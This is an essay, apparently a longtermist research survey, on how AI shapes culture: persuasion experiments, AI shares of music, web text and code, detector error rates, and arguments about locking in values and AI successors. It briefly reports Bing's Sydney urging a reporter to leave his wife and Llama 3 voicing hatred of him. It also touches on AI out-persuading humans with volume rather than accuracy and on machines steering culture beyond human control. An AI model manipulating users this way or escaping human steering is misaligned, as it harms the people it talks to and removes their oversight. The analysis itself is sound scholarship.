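People rated a poem lower when they believed it was by AI, whether or not it was. If that preference lasts, labels could protect human poets even where readers can't tell human poems from AI ones. But labels may do less to stop people from accepting an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That difference would make sense if readers value a poem partly as one person's expression but judge a claim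 about immigration mainly by whether it seems true.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, published experiments on persuasion in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. They were not told which. Afterward, they rated the statement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

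| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
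| AI systems | A prompt to rely on information | About 13 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the average AI. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, since a persuader's share of false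 claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that it had made things up.

This is direct evidence for Ord's remark that truth is only one contributor to an idea's spread. It also bears on the threshold in the example of the harmful diet, which depends on AI passing on bad ideas more readily than people do. The AI systems were better at persuading people, but they argued for whatever position the researchers had assigned, so the experiment can't show which ideas they would promote without an assigned position.

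In a further study, AI also persuaded people to donate more money than human canvassers did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to canvassers from a professional fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from leaving one's fortune to a cause. All the participants had also agreed to be paid for a conversation, and they were talking to strangers. A friend or doctor might be much more persuasive than a champion debater.

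### Learning from the machine

Go players improved after AlphaGo, partly by inventing moves of their own. Researchers used the coaching tool to test whether persuaders could also improve. The tool let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (margin of error −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

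Eight hours is very little compared with the years Go players have spent studying machine games. The skills also differ, since anyone who understands a new Go move can play it and teach it, but nobody can learn to type 294 words in under a second. Machine inventions can enrich human culture if people can use them and pass them on, but they do less for people if their advantage lies in speed or quantity.

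### From minutes to centuries

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants for their views again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered about politics, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. People who use chatbots may have hundreds of conversations in ten months, and nobody has tested whether the small effects that remain from each one add up.

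Chains of models partly avoid this problem because they can go through many generations quickly. If each copying step stood for a human generation of 25 years, 100 rounds of pictures would cover 2,500 years. But the models in these chains never changed, whereas companies replace their models every few months, and Perez and colleagues found that different models had attractors in different places. After a century of new models, the attractors measured in 2024 would be of little use for predicting where culture was heading. The tendency to have attractors at all is more likely to last, since human chains show it too.

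People would also interfere. In the invented example of positivity, the chain approached 0.75. Suppose that after every 50 steps, an editor who dislikes sentimental endings lowers the score by 0.3. The chain then approaches 0.375, half the original value. A fairly small but steady human influence can therefore move a culture far from where machines alone would take it, and the culture would drift back if that influence stopped. This supports the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human participation matters, but it also suggests that people might be able to steer a culture without making most of it.

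None of these experiments combines all the steps in that paper's argument. The chains have no selection, and in the studies of stories, poems and persuasion, people are the judges. A closer test would put people and AI systems in one network, let both create and recommend works, and raise the share of AI from one group to the next. Han and colleagues propose varying the share of AI in this way and feeding the results into evolutionary models. They list the link between short experiments and long-term change as an open question. Such a test could show within weeks whether ideas that harm people start to spread above a threshold, like the 29% in the diet example.

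## How much of today's culture AI produces

In April 2026 the French streaming service Deezer reported that AI had generated nearly 75,000 of the tracks it received each day, or 44%. But AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays on the service, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*. AI's share of what is made can therefore be very different from its share of what people read, watch or hear. Its influence on what people go on to say and make is different again, and much harder to measure.

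### Music uploads and music listening

The number of AI uploads has risen since April. Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June, and on peak days they made up more than half of new music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Wendel (2026) gave the same figures on Deezer's website in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from November, puts the daily number a year earlier at about 50,000. It also says that AI tracks are more than half of daily uploads, but doesn't mention peak days, so the true average is probably nearer to half.

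AI music has so far been added to human music, at least on Deezer, and there is no sign in these figures that people are uploading less. If 75,000 tracks were 44% of the total in April, the service received about 95,000 other tracks a day. If 90,000 were half of the total in June, there were 90,000 others, and more if the average share was below half. The AI share alone can't show whether people are uploading less, because a service that gets 90 human songs and 10 AI songs a day would reach a share of 50% if the AI songs rose to 90 or if the human songs fell to 10. The "other" tracks include songs that people made with some help from AI, which Deezer finds harder to detect.

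Most plays of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, up to 85% in 2025 according to the company. People upload the tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. This is the closest today's music comes to songs made by machines for machines. One man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting over $8 million through such a scheme.

If 85% of these plays are still fake, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Deezer's users listened to an average of almost 132 hours of music in 2026, according to *My Deezer Year 2026* (2026), so the average user would have heard about 12 to 36 minutes of AI music that year. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share reflects its policy as well as its users' tastes. The share might be much higher on a service that recommended AI songs.

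*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that over 53,000 people joined Deezer from other platforms in October, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If the two groups are alike, at least 31% of users have AI music without knowing it.

The 57% is very sensitive to mistakes by Deezer's detector, because a single false alarm is enough to count someone as having AI music. If the detector wrongly flagged one human track in 1,000, about 63% of people with libraries of 1,000 human tracks would appear to have AI music. At one mistake in 10,000, about 10% would. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

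Some AI entertainment has a large human audience. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) cites an estimate that Character.AI, where people talk to invented or imitated characters, had 20 to 28 million monthly users in August 2025. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 73% had used an AI companion, and just over half used one at least a few times a month. An AI-generated country song has topped a Billboard chart, and an AI streamer called Neuro-sama for a time had the most popular channel on Twitch, with 165,268 paying subscribers. These figures show that people will accept AI as an entertainer, but not how much human-made entertainment it displaced, since a teenager who talks to a chatbot might otherwise have been reading, playing a game or talking to a friend.

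### AI text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate for written culture. It analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers often use as training data. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

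This definition covers both a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished and a page that nobody read before it went online, though only the second is a clear case of AI replacing a human writer.

AI text is also most common on websites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them and how important the linking sites are. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, the share was 27.5%. It was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most central sites, although these hold only about 4% of the pages. The 24% figure therefore probably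 overstates how much AI text people see.

For the same reason, we can't compare the 24% with the 29% threshold in the example of the harmful diet. That threshold concerns how often AI passes an idea on to someone, and AI passes nothing on through a page that nobody opens.

The AI-written share is higher among newer web pages because many older ones predate chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure covers only the 10% to 15% of pages that give a publication date. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% among newly published websites in the Internet Archive. Their data ended in mid-2025, about a year before Pew's, so the two results are less similar than they look.

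Newspapers seem to use less AI. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It found AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

### How false positives distort a share

All of these estimates depend on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. The software misses some AI text and flags some human text by mistake. If a share *p* of pages is really by AI, the detector catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share it flags is

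$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

Visokay and colleagues estimated their main detector's false positive rate, *f*, by running it on pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered within websites, so site templates may have triggered many of them. On test sets outside its training data, the detector caught about 72.5% of English text written entirely by AI.

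Suppose AI wrote 100 of every 1,000 pages. Among English-only pages, the detector would catch about 72 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 41 of the other 900. It would report an AI share of about 11%, close to the true 10% only because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Among mixed-language pages, it would wrongly flag about 257 of the 900 and report a share of 33%.

A researcher who knows *s* and *f* can correct for this by solving the equation for *p*:

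$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. The detector's threshold was meant to mislabel 1% of human text as AI-written. If the researcher used that 1% for the mixed-language pages, the formula would raise the reported share from 33% to 45%, when the true share is 10%.

To check whether the flagged pages from before 2022 were really written by humans, Visokay and colleagues ran a more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that their own detector had flagged. Their evidence is weaker outside English, where their detector caught only 36% of the AI text in tests on text from 2023-era models.

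The choice of what to count matters even more than the false alarms. Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, but Pew's figure is 10% for English pages, while theirs is 33% for English-only pages. Pew didn't correct for AI pages that the detector missed, but this explains little of the gap. With a 1% false alarm rate, about what Pew saw on its oldest pages, and the 72.5% detection rate, the formula would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%. The rest presumably comes from other choices. Pew set its own cut-off for how strong the signs of AI had to be and gave the detector all the text on a page. Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and similar material, then left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

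Pew also compared its detector with a commercial one from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most pages are human-written and two detectors that each flagged the same number of pages at random would agree about 90% of the time. The rise in AI text since 2022 is beyond serious doubt, because every method shows it, but estimates of the current level could be off by a factor of two or three, depending on what one counts.

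Detectors are much less reliable for judging whether a particular author used AI. In the English-only example, 41 of the 113 flagged pages were written by humans. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

### Code and mathematics

A company can measure AI's share of its code without a detector, because it can record which tool wrote each line. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in 2026, up from over a quarter in October 2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI that writes code.

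The share of lines that AI wrote doesn't show who decided what the program should do. If an engineer asks for a 500-line program, reads it and rewrites 50 lines, AI has written 90% of the code, but the engineer chose the goal and judged the result. The share of code that no person reviewed would be stronger evidence of replacement.

In mathematics, the only measure available is a count of papers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Mathematicians publish over 100,000 papers a year, so even if all the manuscripts are sound, they are less than 1% of the field's annual output. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A Lean check also doesn't establish whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its formal version means what the manuscript claims. Mathematicians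 will have to judge both, which will take far longer than the model took to write the manuscripts.

| What | AI's share | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tracks on Deezer | Over 50% on peak days | June 2026 | Deezer's detector |
| Plays on Deezer | 1% to 3%, mostly fraudulent | October 2026 | Deezer's detector (Wendel) |
| Web pages in all languages | About 24% | August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors (Visokay and colleagues) |
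| English web pages | 10% | July 2026 | One detector, uncorrected (Pew Research Center) |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT | 35% | July 2026 | The same detector, on pages that give a date |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Company statement |
| New code at Google | 75% | 2026 | Company statement |
| Mathematics | Unknown (722 manuscripts) | October 2026 | Company release, partly checked by computer |

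### What people have picked up from machines

Pew counted words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", and found that their frequency online more than doubled between January 2023 and January 2026. But most of the rise came in the first six months, when the share of .com pages with signs of AI grew by only about one percentage point. For the new AI pages to have caused that rise alone, about one in every twelve words on them would have had to be one of the words Pew counted, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in which pages were collected by the archive that supplied them.

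Speech is better evidence of influence on people, because a person has to say the words. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), identified words that ChatGPT prefers by having it rewrite human texts. They then searched for those words in transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and, in a later version, podcasts. Words such as "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release than their earlier trends would suggest.

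Some speakers may have read out scripts that a chatbot had edited, but this is less likely in unscripted podcasts, where the words also became more common. Others may have learned "delve" from a colleague who learned it from a chatbot, which would still be cultural transmission that began with a machine. The larger limitation is that a word is a small piece of culture, and people who say "delve" more often have not necessarily changed their views.

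Machines have changed how people play Go as well as how they talk. Professional players improved after AlphaGo, and Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether new moves helped explain the improvement. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves and called a move novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained. After superhuman programs appeared, players made novel moves more often, and their novel moves were better than before.

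This is the opposite of the narrowing in the experiments on stories, probably because a Go player, unlike a writer, can test whether an unusual idea works. Dolezal and colleagues found signs of narrowing on the web too. As AI text increased, texts became less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, much as in the chains of models that retold an angry comment. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles.

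### Sydney and a social network for AI agents

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon restricted it, but by then the transcript and many articles about it were online, where other companies could train models on them. In 2024 Roose reported that Meta's model Llama 3 had answered a user's question about him with a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose".

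A persona had thus passed from one company's AI to another's without anyone intending it. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating and wrote about it, so humans were still essential. But a model that has read about Sydney can imitate it only because an earlier AI produced the character. This doesn't mean that the model has acquired Sydney's goals, since it can imitate Hamlet in the same way.

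Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, seemed to be a purer case of AI-made culture because only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, some agents appeared to have founded a religion and others appeared to be plotting against humanity. The security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of almost 90 each.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to assess which agents had acted without human prompting. The software behind many of them activates an agent at regular intervals, so its posts follow a regular pattern unless a human prompts it. Li examined six viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human prompting, and the evidence on the others was mixed or too thin. Timing is only indirect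 evidence, and even an agent that posts with perfect regularity follows a character description that its owner wrote or accepted.

Another 2026 study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined whether Moltbook's agents influenced each other. Agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to those they talked to, and none stayed influential for long. The site had variation and many posts but little transmission, so it provides almost no evidence that machines have already developed their own culture. Later agents with better memories might behave differently. Transmission through training data, as with Sydney, doesn't depend on agents' memories and remains possible.

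### How far each step has moved

AI's role in culture has grown most in the production of new material. It now supplies perhaps half of the new tracks on one music service, a large share of new web pages and most of the new code at two leading companies. But people still request most of this work, often for their own profit, and much of it resembles what already exists.

Machines now pass on culture alongside people. Chatbots teach and entertain millions, and a growing share of the web text used to train new models comes from earlier ones. A Japanese blog post, *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査 「AIだらけ」リンクトインは100万人が「スロップ」通報* (kaztaira, 2026), reports that the internet company Cloudflare found in June that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic. Many bots only copy or index pages, so this doesn't mean that AI makes up most of the web's audience.

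Selection is harder to summarise, because recommender systems were choosing what people see long before chatbots. They learn mainly from what people click on and play. People also still decide what happens to AI music, though software has to find it. Tidal has said it will remove about 29 million fully AI-generated tracks by the end of 2026, Bandcamp has banned AI music, and Deezer is giving users a switch to hide AI music in searches.

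AI's share of new work could rise whether machines are replacing people or helping them, so the number of human works would be more informative. If the roughly 90,000 non-AI tracks that Deezer receives each day fell to 40,000 while genuine plays of AI music rose to a third of the total, AI would be replacing people as makers of music. For code, the useful figure to track is the share that companies deploy without any person having read it. For mathematics, it is the number of new theorems that answer questions no person asked.

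A comparable measure of AI's role in selecting culture would be the share of recommendations and training ratings that come from AI systems with no recent human choices behind them. Nobody seems to publish this figure, although the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends more on selection than on how many songs AI writes.

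## Whether permanence or machine authorship would be good

An AGI that enforced a constitution for a million years could protect people from tyranny or hold them to their founders' mistakes. Machines could give people wonderful songs and stories and still leave them with no say in what their culture becomes. Whether we should want permanence or machine authorship depends on premises about what matters as well as facts about what is feasible, and we can test those premises against particular cases.

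### Why permanence could be a mistake

The main argument against permanence has two premises: our present values contain serious mistakes, and we can't yet tell which ones they are. If both are true, an AGI that enforced all our values would enforce the mistakes too, and nobody could later correct them.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints an interview in which MacAskill supports these premises with the example of Aristotle. Aristotle was brilliant, cared deeply about ethics and was far ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill concludes that if Aristotle could be so wrong, we are probably making comparable mistakes.

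This argument assumes that some changes in values are improvements. Even if values drifted at random, each generation would think its ancestors were wrong, because it would judge them by its own standards. Abolition looks like more than drift, since defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people and rarely had to answer those people's objections. But we can't be as confident that every later change was an improvement.

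Values can also be incomplete. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they want at one time, so whoever writes an AGI's goals will leave out something that later generations recognise as important.

Even a few moral errors could do great damage. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* discusses the possibility that the best future is an extremely narrow target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a really good future requires right answers to ten separate moral questions, and that we have an 80% chance of getting each one right. Our chance of getting all ten right is only about 11%. If further thought raised the chance for each question to 95%, the chance for all ten would be about 60%. But if one wrong answer did only a tenth of the damage, we would lose much less by making our current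 values permanent.

MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may need new generations, as Planck thought science did. That is probably too strong, because many people have changed their moral views within their lifetimes, for example about same-sex marriage, usually after meeting people who disagreed with them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill points out that a dictator need never justify his views to people who disagree, so an immortal one might learn very little.

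### What might deserve permanent protection

A free society without lasting safeguards has to prevent tyranny in every century, because a tyrant with an AGI might need to succeed only once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that making some things last, such as basic human rights, could be good. Some stability may also be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later.

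The fear that rivals will take over helps explain why every group will be tempted to make its values permanent. MacAskill notes that leaving our values open to change can seem reckless, because a fascist regime might one day take over. A fascist could use the same argument to entrench fascism against liberal democracy, so we can't use it to decide which values deserve to be permanent.

Constitutions have protected both good and bad rules from amendment. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that clause before the same date. If the clause had had no end date and an AGI to enforce it, Congress still could not ban the slave trade. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would remove its protection of human dignity.

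The case for permanence is therefore strongest for a few narrow protections. People who live under a permanent ban on torture can still change their minds about religion, property or the rights of animals. Free speech and regular elections also help people discover what the founders got wrong.

Even good rules may not keep people committed to the values behind them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people can use AI agents that refuse to act selfishly on their behalf. The agents make promises credible, so people who are willing to cooperate if others do can do so safely. But selfish people gain more from this, and their share of the population grows until nobody wants the moral AI any more. Cooperation can survive, however, if people can refuse to deal with each other.

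Unlike in the model, citizens could not stop using an AGI-enforced constitution, but their support for it might still fade in a similar way. The AGI would then be protecting rights that most citizens no longer valued, and they might vote those rights away if they could amend the constitution.

### Stability with exceptions

Finnveden and colleagues think the best arrangement might be an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Its AGI would stop coups and ignore a president who ruled by decree, but it would enforce a new amendment if citizens debated it for a year and passed it in a free vote. Founding such an institution would require some of the same technology as a regime that wanted to prevent all change, so someone who gained control early enough could leave out the exceptions.

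Ord's "long reflection" applies this idea to the whole of humanity. In *The Precipice*, he proposes that we first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keep it there. We would then work out what we really want before doing anything irreversible, and only then try to achieve it. *Long reflection*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects proposals for how long this should take. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

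In one of the interviews that MichaelA reprints, MacAskill imagines a "long reflection" in which ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. That would take up only a thousandth of one per cent of a billion-year future. AI systems could supply arguments while people made the judgements, at least at first. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he now treats the long reflection as only one way to put society on course for a very good future. He still wants enough stability to protect open debate.

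Hanson objects in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that small choices by many people add up to practically irreversible changes within decades. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

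The founders could avoid that veto by requiring a regular vote to continue the reflection, but impatient voters could then end it before anyone had learned much. A narrower plan would answer more of Hanson's objection. It might forbid only a few actions, such as claiming other star systems, and let ordinary life keep changing. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and Ord wants as few binding international rules as possible.

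A narrower plan would also help address the concern in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress. It would do less about a problem raised by Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes. Gloor thinks that careful and compassionate people would avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway if they controlled the future. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return before such people are in charge.

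### Who decides which changes count

Suppose the constitution that gives every citizen one vote also allows amendments by majority vote, and citizens propose to let copied people vote. Of the 100 million citizens who have never been copied, 40% support the amendment, as do 90% of the 50 million copies. The amendment fails if only the uncopied citizens vote, but passes with about 57% if everyone does. The result depends on who is entitled to vote, and citizens can't settle that through the same vote.

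The regime could ask the founders' AGI, then check the answer for drift by putting it to a less-informed copy, as Finnveden and colleagues propose. But suppose a Greek city had preserved Aristotle's mind as its judge. If he heard that his better-informed copies wanted to free every slave, he might well conclude that they had been corrupted. If the founders' values are bad, a test meant to prevent drift can also block moral progress.

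Another possibility is to let a wiser AI decide. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that AI systems would find them. They would then disagree with us only where our list of values was wrong. But citizens might not be able to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. MacAskill is sympathetic to the idea of objective moral truth but thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

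*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* lists another option, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The AI would still need to know whose wishes to extrapolate, so the question about the copies would arise again.

Whichever method the founders choose, they must start with some electorate or judge that the method did not select. Exceptions can reduce the founders' influence over later generations but can't remove it. The founders could at least make disputed decisions temporary. For instance, copies might vote for twenty years, after which the uncopied citizens would decide whether to renew the right. That rule favours the uncopied citizens, and the copies could reasonably complain, but an unfair rule that expires is easier to correct than one that an AGI enforces forever.

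A free vote may also be less independent than it looks. In experiments, AI systems have persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. If AI wrote most of what citizens read, a change might count as endorsed under the constitution even though AI had supplied nearly all the arguments for it.

### A world of excellent culture that people do not steer

Suppose that by 2200 AI systems write every novel, song and school lesson that reaches more than a few people. They also choose what to recommend, and over the decades they change what their stories present as good. People love the results. They are healthy and well educated and have close friends. They can still write and sing at home, but no vote or boycott affects what the AI systems make.

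If culture matters only for its effects on human welfare, this world is better than ours because people get more from their songs. Having machines write songs would be no more a loss than having them wash clothes. Someone who holds this view can still worry that nobody will be able to correct the machines if they start doing harm, but that worry is about risk, and it disappears if we assume that no harm ever comes.

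Whether this would be good also depends on what welfare is. If it consists of pleasure or satisfied desires, people in 2200 would have plenty of it, although the machines would have shaped many of those desires. If it also requires achievement, some people would be worse off than they feel.

Others think that taking part in culture and governing ourselves matter even when they don't make us happier. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experience we liked. He thought we would refuse, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. People in 2200 have real friends and go to real concerts, so their world is far from Nozick's machine, but they receive their shared culture without helping to make it.

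Most people have never had much influence on culture. A farmer in 1700 wrote no famous songs and had little say in what the Church taught, but other people had that influence, and his grandchildren could gain a share of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has largely set its own goals throughout history, although many people believed those goals came from God. In the 2200 scenario, nobody can set them. If people had chosen this arrangement and could take control back, it would be more like hiring an architect, and those who value self-government would have much less to object to.

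Moravec saw machines as humanity's children and welcomed them as the heirs to human culture. In *The future of AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and thinks we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us.

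People with this outlook don't see the loss of human control in 2200 as a tragedy. They might even regret that the machines still put so much effort into pleasing human audiences. Many also care what happens to us, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some of these "successionists" explicitly oppose human suffering.

Inevitability is a weak reason to welcome something, since the death of the Sun is inevitable too. The comparison with children is more persuasive, because parents accept that their children will outgrow them. But parents don't usually have to disappear to make room, and they hope their children will have good lives and keep some of what they taught them. At the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could instead remain a tool that helps people flourish.

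*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas will spread because they ease the distress of thinking about AI's dangers. That may be true, but a comforting belief can still be correct, and the belief that nothing could replace us is also comforting.

A different answer is that value depends on whether anyone is conscious to experience it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with technology far beyond ours but no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. The world of 2200 differs because people enjoy the songs. But if the last people died and the systems went on composing and recommending songs for each other, the music, however intricate, would be worthless on this view unless those systems felt something.

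Those who want AI heirs must therefore show that the heirs would be conscious, or argue that knowledge and complexity are valuable even if nobody experiences them. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) claims that AI systems will never understand joy or suffering, and so will never develop lasting ethics or deserve to lead. Heylighen also thinks that language models lack anything equivalent to feelings, yet he finds recent chatbots quite good at resolving moral dilemmas. If he is right, machines could steer a culture well without feeling anything, but other beings would be needed to enjoy it.

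### What the AI guardians might be owed

If AI systems can be conscious, machine culture might keep its value after people were gone. But the AGI systems guarding a permanent constitution could then suffer from the resets and tests that keep their values from drifting. *AGI and Lock-in* itself raises the question of whether an institution that did this would be a moral catastrophe if the systems were moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake.

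Finnveden and colleagues illustrate how thoroughly testers could examine a mind with the example of a digital human. The testers could question thousands of copies in stressful situations, drug some of them, and keep others in simulated environments for years. Doing this to people would plainly be wrong. A regime that ran 1,000 such tests a day for a million years would run about 365 billion, or several for every human who has ever lived.

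Heylighen doubts that language models have feelings because he links feelings to the need to stay alive. This offers only limited reassurance, since a guardian built to protect itself and its constitution for a million years might resemble a living thing more closely than today's chatbots do. The case for its moral status would be stronger still if it were a copy of a founder's brain.

Whether a reset does harm also depends on what it destroys. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) treats an AI's identity as a pattern of information that several systems can share to different degrees. On this view, deleting one of many identical copies destroys almost nothing, but deleting a copy with its own memories destroys the information only that copy had.

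Suppose nine copies of the founders' AGI share 1,000 units of information, and each learns 10 more while it considers a case. Deleting one copy loses about 1% of what it knew. If that copy had instead served for decades and learned 1,000 units of its own, deleting it would lose half. On this account, reloading the founders' AGI for an afternoon and then deleting it would be fairly harmless, but resetting an experienced official would be much more serious.

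Hendrycks's formula works less well for pain. It divides the credit for shared information among all the copies that carry it, so from the AI's own point of view a thousand identical copies in distress would count for no more than one. That seems wrong if each copy feels the distress.

Finnveden and colleagues think we may well be able to design AGI systems that these procedures don't harm, since such minds could differ greatly from ours. An AGI that cared only about the constitution might welcome a reset that kept it loyal. But a regime could also design its human subjects to welcome obedience, and few of us would think this made their treatment acceptable. The cases differ if the AGI has no other interests that the reset would frustrate.

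*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points to a further conflict. Reflecting on its goals may lead an AI to change them. A regime that wanted stability would therefore have a reason to suppress self-reflection, which is also one of the abilities that might make an AI a person.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* uses the welfare of digital minds as an example of a value that people writing an AGI's goals in 2026 might neglect. By 2050, the system could be too entrenched for anyone to correct the omission. If a constitution had already classed all AI systems as property, the AI systems guarding it would have to enforce that rule against themselves.

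## What the scenarios imply for longtermist priorities

Many longtermists prioritize preventing human extinction because it is permanent. If an AGI could make a constitution or a culture almost as permanent, they would also have reason to care which constitution or culture it was. The strength of that reason depends on how long these would last and on whether anyone today can tell which ones would be good.

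### Whether effects wash out

According to the wash-out objection, unless what we do today prevents extinction, it will hardly change the year 1,000,000 or will change it in ways nobody can foresee. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought in 1903 that no rational person would rely on a forecast of effects more than a few centuries ahead. It also cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of experts' predictions fell to slightly above chance within about five years.

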